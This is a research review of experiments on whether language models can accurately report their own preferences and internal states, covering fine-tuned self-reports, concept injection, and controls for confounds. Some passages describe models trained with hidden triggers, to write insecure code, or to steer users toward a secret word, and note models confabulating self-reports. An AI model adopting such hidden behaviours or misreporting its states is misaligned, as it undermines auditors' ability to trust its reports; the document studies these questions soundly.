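A stored description can be accurate in the situations researchers tested and wrong elsewhere. For example, a model trained on gambles for money might take risks with money but be cautious about a patient's medication. If it has stored "I take risks", its self-report about medication will be wrong. A report based on whatever drives its choices about medication would be right. Auditors most need self-reports about untested situations, and training can't supply a separate description for each of them.

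Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this concern is realistic. They found that training models on their own measured rates improved their reports of such rates, but not their predictions from the exact test questions. The models could use what they had learned about themselves only in the form in which they had learned it.

### Training models to report their preferences

One way to look for stored descriptions is to ask a model about preferences it did not learn from fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues did this in the second of two follow-ups to their experiment with invented shoppers. In the first, they asked about preferences the model had learned from fine-tuning.

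In the first follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again, this time on correct reports, which gave each character's target weights. They trained on 50 characters and tested on the other 50, then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. They used target weights because the weights the models had learned probably still reflected some common sense about what people like. Training on the learned weights could have rewarded the models for reporting common sense.

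In the second follow-up, the researchers trained the models on reports for all 100 characters and tested them on 100 new characters, each with a new kind of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. No fine-tuning had given the models preferences for these new characters, so the models chose based on what they already associated with each one. The researchers scored the reports against these "native" preferences, which they estimated from the models' choices as before.

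| Preferences reported | Model | Correlation before report training | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Taught by fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Native | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The average improvement across the two models was above zero for both taught preferences (95% interval 0.16 to 0.29) and native ones (0.21 to 0.35).

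The results for taught preferences rule out guessing, because the preference weights were random and the report training didn't include the answers for the characters in the test. They don't rule out that the model learned descriptions of the preferences. The original fine-tuning covered every character, so it could have stored a description of each one's preferences, which the report training then made easier to express.

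The fine-tuning can't have stored descriptions of the native preferences, since it never mentioned these characters or their choices. But the preferences weren't random, so general knowledge could help with both the choices and the reports. If pretraining included text about Jean Valjean's poverty, the model may choose the cheap cereal and report that price matters to him. Pretraining would then have produced both the choice and the report, which is causal bypassing at an earlier stage of training.

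The improvement may also come partly from learning how to use the scale. A model asked how heavily it weights price might answer +80 because price matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80 because it prefers lower prices. Correct examples would teach it this convention, and the correlation would rise even if its self-knowledge had not improved.

Researchers could test whether general knowledge explains GPT-4o's reports by measuring self-advantage, which here means whether those reports fit GPT-4o's own native preferences better than GPT-4o-mini's.

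### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Looking inside a model can show whether its choices and reports have a common cause. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on either risky or safe choices. They then measured what the training added to the model's activations as it read a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For both texts, the additions lay almost along a single line. For the safe model, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers also trained a single vector to add to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, and this worked about as well as fine-tuning.

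Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain this. The original model represents the concept of risk and uses it in many tasks. Training pushes the activations towards this representation, which makes the model both choose risky options and describe itself as risky.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game. In the game, the model tries to get the user to say a secret word without using the word itself, and the researchers later ask which word it was trying to get. With a single pattern added, the model described the trained behaviour correctly in 87% of answers about code and 61% to 66% of answers about the secret word, compared with 100% for risk. Fine-tuning gave similar figures.

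The patterns for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When the researchers used a pattern from one setting in the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers were correct. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to have given the models a general ability to inspect themselves, although this comparison wouldn't detect an ability they already had. It seems more likely that each pattern produced its own self-description along with the behaviour.

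Some of the questions were also easy to answer by a shortcut. For example, the model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety. A pattern that makes "risk" more probable produces the right answer even if it gives the model no information about its own choices. Asking the same model whether a typical bank manager prefers risk or safety would help to show whether the pattern affects only self-descriptions.

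Whether this counts as causal bypassing depends on which state the report is supposed to describe. The report does depend on the general push towards risk. But if it is supposed to describe how the model compares two gambles, the push could produce the words "I take risks" without involving that process.

A general push towards taking risks would also contain no information about when the model takes them. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Gemma learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. This is weak evidence, because models did better at the same task in an earlier study.

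In models without such training, different patterns can control choices and reports. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four openly available models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using two gambling games to measure behaviour and two questionnaires to measure self-reports. Patterns derived from descriptions of personality clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change the gambling in any of 40 tests. Patterns derived from the models' own gambling changed the gambling in all 16 tests, but only weakly affected the questionnaire answers.

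Patterns derived from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" affected both gambling and self-reports. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of these patterns associated with simple cues, such as choosing larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained. They could also combine a pattern for gambling with one for self-reports so that a model gambled more while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. Moving the two in opposite directions worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

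A match between a model's choices and its reports is therefore weak evidence that they share a cause. Fine-tuning may still create a link between them that the original model lacks, and the study doesn't rule this out.

The strongest evidence for such a link comes from the more complex preferences of invented shoppers, which a single push towards risk could not describe. Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reporters used more similar parts of their added weights for choosing and reporting than inaccurate reporters did. To check this, they ranked blocks of the added weights by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked blocks, and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer blocks than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

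If training had stored a separate description for reporting, the weights that mattered most for choosing should have done little to restore the reports. The result counts against complete bypassing in these models. It fits a single stored preference that the model uses for both choosing and reporting, so changing the preference would change both. But the model might have stored that preference as a fact about the character, and the result does not show that the model observes itself choosing.

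The method also can't yet settle individual cases. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, and within one model, similarity only weakly predicted which characters' preferences the model reported well (a correlation of 0.20). Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism.

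### An intervention with no other route to the report

A better intervention would create or change an internal state and have no plausible way of producing the correct report except through that state. Fine-tuning on risky choices doesn't qualify, because a model can easily learn the words "I take risks" along with the choices. No current method changes one state and leaves everything else alone, so researchers have to judge whether another route is plausible.

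Concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model while it runs, appears to be a better test. Suppose researchers inject a pattern for text in capital letters and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The pattern represents capital letters, not injections, so it is hard to see how it could make the model say "yes" unless the model detected the change. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because the pattern can directly make the model say the word, as in Lindsey's example of "love".

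But an injected concept might lead a model to say "yes" even if the model has not detected an injection. The concept might make the model steer the conversation towards it, and saying "yes" lets the model name the concept naturally. Similarly, suppose a playwright could win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who stimulated patients' brains and asked what they felt. The playwright could have a patient answer, "Yes, I see an aardvark." The patient would say "yes" only because it lets the playwright use the word.

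Lindsey tested this by adding a line to the prompt: "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." A model inclined to talk about aardvarks could now answer "no" and talk about them anyway. The results were similar to those with the original prompt.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two openly available models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. They also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. With both prompts, the models still detected some injections and never reported one when there was none.

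The absence of false alarms doesn't count against the playwright explanation, because a model with no injected concept has no reason to say "yes". Detection continued when "yes" was no longer the only way to introduce the concept, or when mentioning it carried a penalty, which makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. "Yes" might still be the most natural way to introduce a concept, and the model might ignore the penalty. A harder test would be to tell the model that any injected thought will be about another topic, such as volcanoes. A model pushed towards mentioning aardvarks would then have a reason to say "no".

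Two further findings are hard to explain this way. In Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, which would not have won the playwright's bet. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues stopped the injection before asking about it, so the injected pattern could affect the answer only through what remained in the model's activations from the earlier text.

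## Changing the model's activations and asking what it notices

With concept injection, researchers choose the internal state themselves, so neither the model's training nor the text it reads contains the right answer.

### The procedure

Most studies follow the steps that Lindsey used:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply.
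2. Record the activations for the same prompt with many other words, and average them.
3. Subtract this average from the activations for bread. All the prompts ask the model to talk about something, so the subtraction removes what they share and leaves a pattern that mostly represents bread. This pattern is the concept vector.
4. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
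5. Add the concept vector to the activations at the chosen layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

The last step uses the formula

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activations, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but three invented ones show the arithmetic. If the activations are (5, 1, 3) for bread and (4, 1, 1) on average for other words, v is (1, 0, 2). At a strength of 2, the injection turns activations of (3, 2, 1) into (5, 2, 5).

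A concept vector may carry unintended meanings, so researchers should check it before using it. They can add it to the model's activations while the model writes on any topic and see whether the concept appears in the text.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

The model usually denies detecting anything if the injection is too weak, and talks about the concept instead of reporting an injected thought if it is too strong. For example, a strong injection of "vegetables" made Claude Opus 4.1 answer "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Detection in Opus 4.1 worked best when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Injections in later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without reporting an injected thought.

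The same α can have very different effects at different layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B were about twenty times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21. They therefore scaled each injection to the size of the activations it changed:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original activations and v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1. With α = 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the original activations. Gemma both detected and named 38% of concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, but none of those injected at layer 21. It missed most injections at α = 0.1, and at α = 0.4 or above its replies could fail to follow the required format.

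Trying many settings and reporting only the best one exaggerates success, for the same reason as trying many wordings of a question. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose their settings using 50 concepts and then tested them on 100 others, where the success rate was 33%.

### Control trials and the order of the reply

A model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every injection. Researchers therefore include control trials, which use the same prompt with no injection, and compare the detection rate with the false-positive rate.

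Lindsey counted an injection trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies.

A model's claim to detect an injection is better evidence if it comes before the injected word, because a model can notice an odd word in its own reply. After a late-layer injection of "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to "yes".

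### What Lindsey found

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models with concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. At the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 50 words, the 20% has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, and choosing the best settings may have raised it a little, but it is still well above the false-positive rate.

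Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. Injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B to a general push towards "yes".

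The model did not report most injections, even when they clearly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model reported injections much more often when the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

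Successful replies often included details the experiment could not check. For example, Opus 4.1 might add that a thought felt intrusive or came with an emotion. Researchers know which concept they injected, so they can verify whether the model detected and named it correctly, but Lindsey warns that the other details may be invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model then had to name the word it was thinking about or copy out the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. But naming the word is weak evidence of self-knowledge, as in the example of "love".

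Models that also read images are worse at distinguishing an injected concept from their input. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six of them, and only Gemma-3-27B reliably named injected concepts. With a plain grey image, it detected and named 35% of them without claiming to see them, and gave 3 false positives in 972 control trials. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell to 3%. With a stronger injection and a grey image, it claimed to see the injected object in 51% of trials.

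### The prefill experiment

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states when nobody mentions injections. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and started the model's reply for it with an unrelated word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that word, models usually answered that it was an accident.

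A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response, as any reader could. It could also compare the word with its activations from just before the reply, which contain a prediction of what it was about to write. Lindsey separated these possibilities by keeping the text the same but injecting "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 was then more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it.

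Injecting a random other concept instead of the one matching the word did not have the same effect. The timing also mattered. When Lindsey injected "bread" only during the later question about whether the model had meant to say it, the model did not become more willing to accept the word.

The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. It is less clear that the model was checking an intention. The injection may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable response. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge what it is about. A useful control would make the same injection and ask whether "bread" would be a reasonable response from someone else.

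The best layer for this experiment was slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injections at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the model probably has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect its own states.

### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the injection continues while the model replies, so it can influence each word directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this in *Latent Introspection* by stopping the injection before they asked about it. They injected each concept into the middle third of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's layers while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then measured the probability of "yes", which can reveal changes too small to show up in sampled answers.

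When the researchers gave the model a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a summary of Lindsey's findings and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. The probability was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also looked at what the model would have answered at each layer by applying its final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to that layer's activations. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the output. Sampled answers can therefore omit information that the model has computed, although a signal in an intermediate layer, like a probe's findings, is not yet a self-report.

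To test whether the model could identify the injected concept, the researchers gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured success by the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. If the nine concepts were equally likely and the model always chose correctly, this would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with the plain description, 1.05 with the added document and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. With that best prompt, it almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

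These scores rule out an effect of mere noise, but they don't show that the model recognised an injection. The concept may have remained active and made the model more likely to choose its number from the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the model identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance.

The results also depended heavily on wording. Qwen did better when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" than when given an accurate description of the injection. It did about as well when the prompt falsely described the change as fine-tuning, so it apparently could not identify the kind of change. The document that helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A researcher who tries only one prompt can therefore easily miss an ability the model has.

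### How a "no" turns into a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection through the layers of Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts, and the model detected about 39% of the injections. The rate ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

They used a separately trained approximation of the model that breaks its activity down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. Two groups of features seemed to control the answer:

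- Gate features push the model towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
- Evidence carriers respond to injected concepts and suppress the gate features. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes only a little. Some are specific to a topic, such as features for geological terms that respond to an injection of "granite".

On this account, the model answers "no" by default. An injection activates enough evidence carriers to suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely. To test this, the researchers injected concepts but set the gate features back to their values from runs without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injection trials into runs with no injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25% of the time.

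Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the model. To measure naming separately from detection, the researchers prefilled the reply with a claim that the model had detected a thought. Resetting the gates then reduced the rate of correct naming only from 58% to 46%.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examined the same question without an approximation of the model. It asked models which position in a text had been altered and scored only the first piece of the answer, so that a model could not read its own reply. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the correct position from ten options 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

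The study traced the answers to attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it chose. Making those later heads attend to a different position often made the model choose that position instead. Macar and colleagues found that attention heads mattered little for detection in Gemma3-27B. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that has to report a position needs to carry information about where the injection was.

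Both studies show that detection involves more than an injected concept directly making the model say that concept's name, but they don't settle whether the model represents the injection as one of its own states. Evidence carriers and gates could work like a more elaborate version of the rule that prints a message when activations grow too large.

### The effect of post-training

Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its answers were uninformative. Lindsey found that Claude models that had only been pretrained similarly failed to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

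To find out which stage of training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each stage. Fine-tuning on example replies did not help. The ability appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. They then trained their own versions, starting from the model fine-tuned on examples.

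| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Developers' version fine-tuned on examples | −11.5 points |
| Researchers' version with more fine-tuning, on preferred replies only | −13.5 points |
| Developers' version after DPO | +9.8 points |
| Researchers' version after DPO | +14.4 points |
| Researchers' version after DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
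| Researchers' version after DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

Training on the better replies alone did not work, so the contrast between better and worse replies seems to be what matters. No single topic in the preference data was necessary. Much of the improvement came from fewer false positives, which fits the idea that this training makes the model answer "no" by default, and that an injection can then override this default.

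Other parts of assistant training may make models less willing to report injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusals from Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

They also used examples of correct reports about 400 concepts to train a single fixed pattern to add to the model's activations. On 100 new concepts, adding this pattern raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding false positives. As with trained adapters, this result does not show that the model would use the information without help.

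### Which part of a concept a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines what makes an injected concept reportable in a newer Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic prefilled the reply with a claim that the model had detected a thought, then let the model name it. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a pattern for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, it answered "lightning", and it named the injected concept in most trials. Because the prefilled text already claimed a detection, the experiment tested only whether the model could name the concept.

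The patterns came from a method that finds, for each word, the change in activations that makes the model more likely to write that word later. The researchers then made concept vectors much as Lindsey did and split each one in two. One part was made up of these patterns and typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When injected alone, it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure word patterns did. The rest of the vector rarely did, even when injected at several times the strength.

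A model may therefore be unable to report most of what a concept vector contains. If so, it could report only states that it already represents in a form close to words, though other states could also affect its behaviour.

### From injected concepts to ordinary behaviour

Models never encounter concept injection in training or ordinary use. A model might detect an injected concept because it doesn't fit the context, yet fail to notice a normal state that fits. It might also have some access to its normal states but fail to recognise an injected concept.

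More natural states are difficult to use because the text usually reveals them. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations resembled the concept vector for aquariums more than when they were told not to think about aquariums. The models' own processing produced this state, but a correct report of it would prove little because the instruction mentions aquariums.

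Detecting an injection also doesn't show that a model knows its ordinary dispositions, such as how often it gives up correct answers when users object. "Bread" is a single concept that is active when the question is asked, but Blandfort and Pawar suggest that there may be no single pattern for how often a model gives up correct answers.

A closer test is to inject a state that changes the model's behaviour and ask the model about that state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* did this with a pain pattern. Researchers could still read the resulting state from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one test, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

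## Testing simpler explanations for reports about activations

If a model answers "yes" only when researchers inject a concept, the injection must have caused the answer, but the model may not have detected anything. The injection might make "yes" a more likely answer to any question, or make the model less sure of every answer. The model might also notice something odd without recognizing that it is in its own activations. To test these explanations, researchers can ask other questions under the same injection, or ask the same question after creating the oddity in another way.

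### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey checked for this by counting how often Claude answered "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection, but a count can hide a push. Let d be a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers and the sampling temperature is 1,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 5 to d, the log-odds of "yes", whatever the question. If the question about injected thoughts starts at d = −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 95%. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at d = −10, the probability rises only to 0.7%. The model would seem to have detected the injection, even though it raised d by the same amount for both questions.

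Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, therefore compared d itself across questions. In Mistral 22B and several smaller models, injections changed d for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" much as they did for the question about injected thoughts, across layers and injection strengths.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer match in Llama-3.1-8B. After correction for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect 97.3% of strong injections in its first layer. These injections raised d by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is "no". Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. A general push toward "yes" therefore explains the whole apparent effect in this small model.

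This explanation does not account for the results in two much larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

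They also asked 20 unrelated questions during injections. Of the 18 that Qwen normally answered with "no", 17 got a "yes" in fewer than 3% of trials. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. To check whether injections pushed Qwen toward "yes" without changing its final answer, they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. Injections mostly made "yes" less likely relative to "no" for the unrelated questions, but much more likely in the middle layers for the detection question, even in trials where Qwen finally answered "no".

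Injection could still push a model toward answering yes only on questions that resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the wording of the experiment, including the statement that half the trials would be controls, but asked about things that could not be true. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to have hands it could feel in 29% of coherent replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Detection rates in the same range of layers were between 30% and 60%, so a tendency to agree may explain much of the detection, but probably not all of it.

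They also showed the models a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. Yet at many layers, models under injection said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves, so a "yes" at those layers is not evidence that a model detected the injection.

At other layers, the models said "yes" much less often about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence of direct access, but later lost confidence in that. The transcript made the prompt much longer, and when they asked about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, the rate of "yes" fell to about the same level. They then tried a short question about another model, called Chat. This produced many more "yes" answers than the transcript had, but often still clearly fewer than the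 question about the model itself.

The remaining gap is better evidence than the original one. It also helps with a weakness in the questions about hands and cows, which a model might reject just because they are absurd, because an injection into Chat is about as plausible as an injection into Qwen. But Lederman and Mahowald note that the prompt used an unfamiliar conversational role for Chat, and small changes in wording alter the results a lot.

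### Less confidence in every answer

An injection might also disturb the model's processing so much that it becomes less sure of any answer. A confident "no" would then move towards "yes", and a confident "yes" towards "no". Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, tested this in 14 openly available models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The main measure was

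introspection score = change in d for the detection question − change in d for factual questions

where each change compares d with and without the injection. The average score across models was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models varied widely, from 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

Sridharan found that the starting value of d predicted much of this variation. Answers that started as a confident "no" moved furthest towards "yes". A positive score could therefore arise simply because the detection question started further below zero than the factual ones.

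Sridharan reversed the questions to distinguish lost confidence from a push towards "yes". The factual questions now had "yes" as the right answer ("Is the Earth round?"), and the detection question became "Was this a control trial?" A push towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answers to the factual questions, whereas lost confidence would weaken them. In several models, including Qwen-235B, they became weaker. Other models fit neither pattern. For example, injections made Qwen-14B more likely to say that there had been no injection.

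Lederman and Mahowald's data weakly suggest the same loss of confidence. Qwen answered "yes" to two of their 20 questions without an injection, but during injections it answered "yes" to these only 54% and 51.5% of the time. The researchers asked each question just once without an injection, so the starting rates are uncertain.

The average score of nearly zero is weaker evidence against detection than it looks, because it covers every layer and strength. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, the same Qwen model had a detection rate of 54% at one layer and under 4% at another. An ability that works at only a few layers would barely affect the average. A fairer comparison would use the layers where detection works best, and factual questions that start at the same value of d as the detection question.

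Another objection is that Sridharan left the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise at the point where d is measured. A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection*, which stopped its injections before asking about them, raised this in a reply to Sridharan's post. The reply argues that stopping earlier would remove much of this noise, so Sridharan's results may not apply to experiments that do so.

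### Asking where the injection was

Neither a push towards "yes" nor a general loss of confidence would help a model work out where an injection occurred. After finding only confusion in small models, Godet used this fact to design the test in *Introspection via localization* (2025). The model reads five numbered sentences, and a concept is injected only while it processes one of them. Godet starts the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and the model supplies the number.

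Each trial injects the same concept into each of the five sentences in turn. A model that always chose sentence 2, or always chose the sentence closest in meaning to the concept, would be right one time in five. Models with about 1 billion weights or more did better than this, and accuracy rose with size. Gemma-3-27B was right 98% of the time at its best layer, though over only 50 predictions.

Hahami and colleagues ran a similar test with ten sentences on Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which a push towards "yes" had explained all the earlier results. It chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do both tasks only when the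 injection was in an early layer.

Godet suggests that localisation works better than detection because detection also depends on how readily the model reports noticing something. In the localisation test, the prefilled reply already contains that report. Researchers also found a high probability of "yes" in the middle layers of models that went on to answer "no", which fits this explanation.

It is less clear that the models are reporting an injection. When a reader of Godet's post asked which sentence was the most abstract, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights picked the injected one at least as often as when it was asked about injected thoughts. Godet had made the concept vectors by subtracting words such as "dog" from more general ones such as "animal", so the injection may have made the sentence seem abstract. When asked which sentence it preferred, the model picked the injected one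 only as often as chance, so the injection does not simply make the model say that sentence's number.

Godet argues that these results further support introspection because an injected thought would naturally make a sentence seem abstract. But a model could also pick the sentence because it seems unusual, without representing anything about its own activations. The model has to choose one of the five sentences, so it could answer correctly without distinguishing an injection from anything else that might make a sentence stand out.

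### Guessing the concept

A model that has detected an injection may still be guessing when it names the concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (74.8%) were "apple". With no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word", so "apple" seems to be its default word. Lederman and Mahowald cannot explain why "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, even though Llama almost never chose it when asked to name a word.

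They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They argue that if the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would tend to be related to it. But the grading largely rules out related wrong guesses, because the grader was told to count anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", and only clearly unrelated concepts as wrong. Qwen's low accuracy is better evidence for their conclusion. Even with this lenient grading, it named the right concept in at most 14% of replies at any layer.

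Three further experiments separate detection from naming:

- The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Blood". At Qwen's most affected layers, this raised correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4. Neither model claimed a detection when the word appeared without an injection.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
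- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

These results suggest that many correct names come from the injection itself, which keeps making the concept more likely as the reply goes on. They don't rule out that some information about the concept also reaches the model's report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could still pick some concepts from a list after the injection had stopped, though it may not have recognised them as injected.

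Sridharan tested recognition more directly by naming a concept in the question. The model might read "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" while the researcher injected either oceans or an unrelated concept such as masquerades. The measure was

mismatch gap = d when the concepts match − d when they differ

A model that recognised the concept should have a positive gap. None of the 14 models had a gap clearly different from zero. Since "yes" is the right answer only when the concepts match, the models failed to use information about which concept the researcher had injected. A model that could detect an injection without identifying the concept would fail in the same way, so the test does not rule out that the models detected something.

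### Noticing anything unusual

Singh and colleagues suggest that models may detect injections through a general ability to notice unusual input. To test this, they made the input unusual using text alone, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi. In this condition, which they call "gaslight", they change the model's activations only through the text it reads.

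Three models with 27 to 72 billion weights first had to choose between reporting an injected thought and reporting no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved somewhat like Claude in Lindsey's experiment, with few false alarms and some correct detections. But they also reported an injected thought in many gaslight trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything in either condition, so its answers provide little evidence for or against this explanation.

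When models chose "injected thought" in gaslight trials, their answers were hard to interpret because the question offered no option for an instruction in the prompt. Singh and colleagues added that option. With three options, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Gemma mostly chose no intervention and Qwen almost always did. None of them could reliably distinguish a thought prompted by text from an injected one. A second wording of the question changed Llama's pattern of answers, but the models still could not reliably make this distinction.

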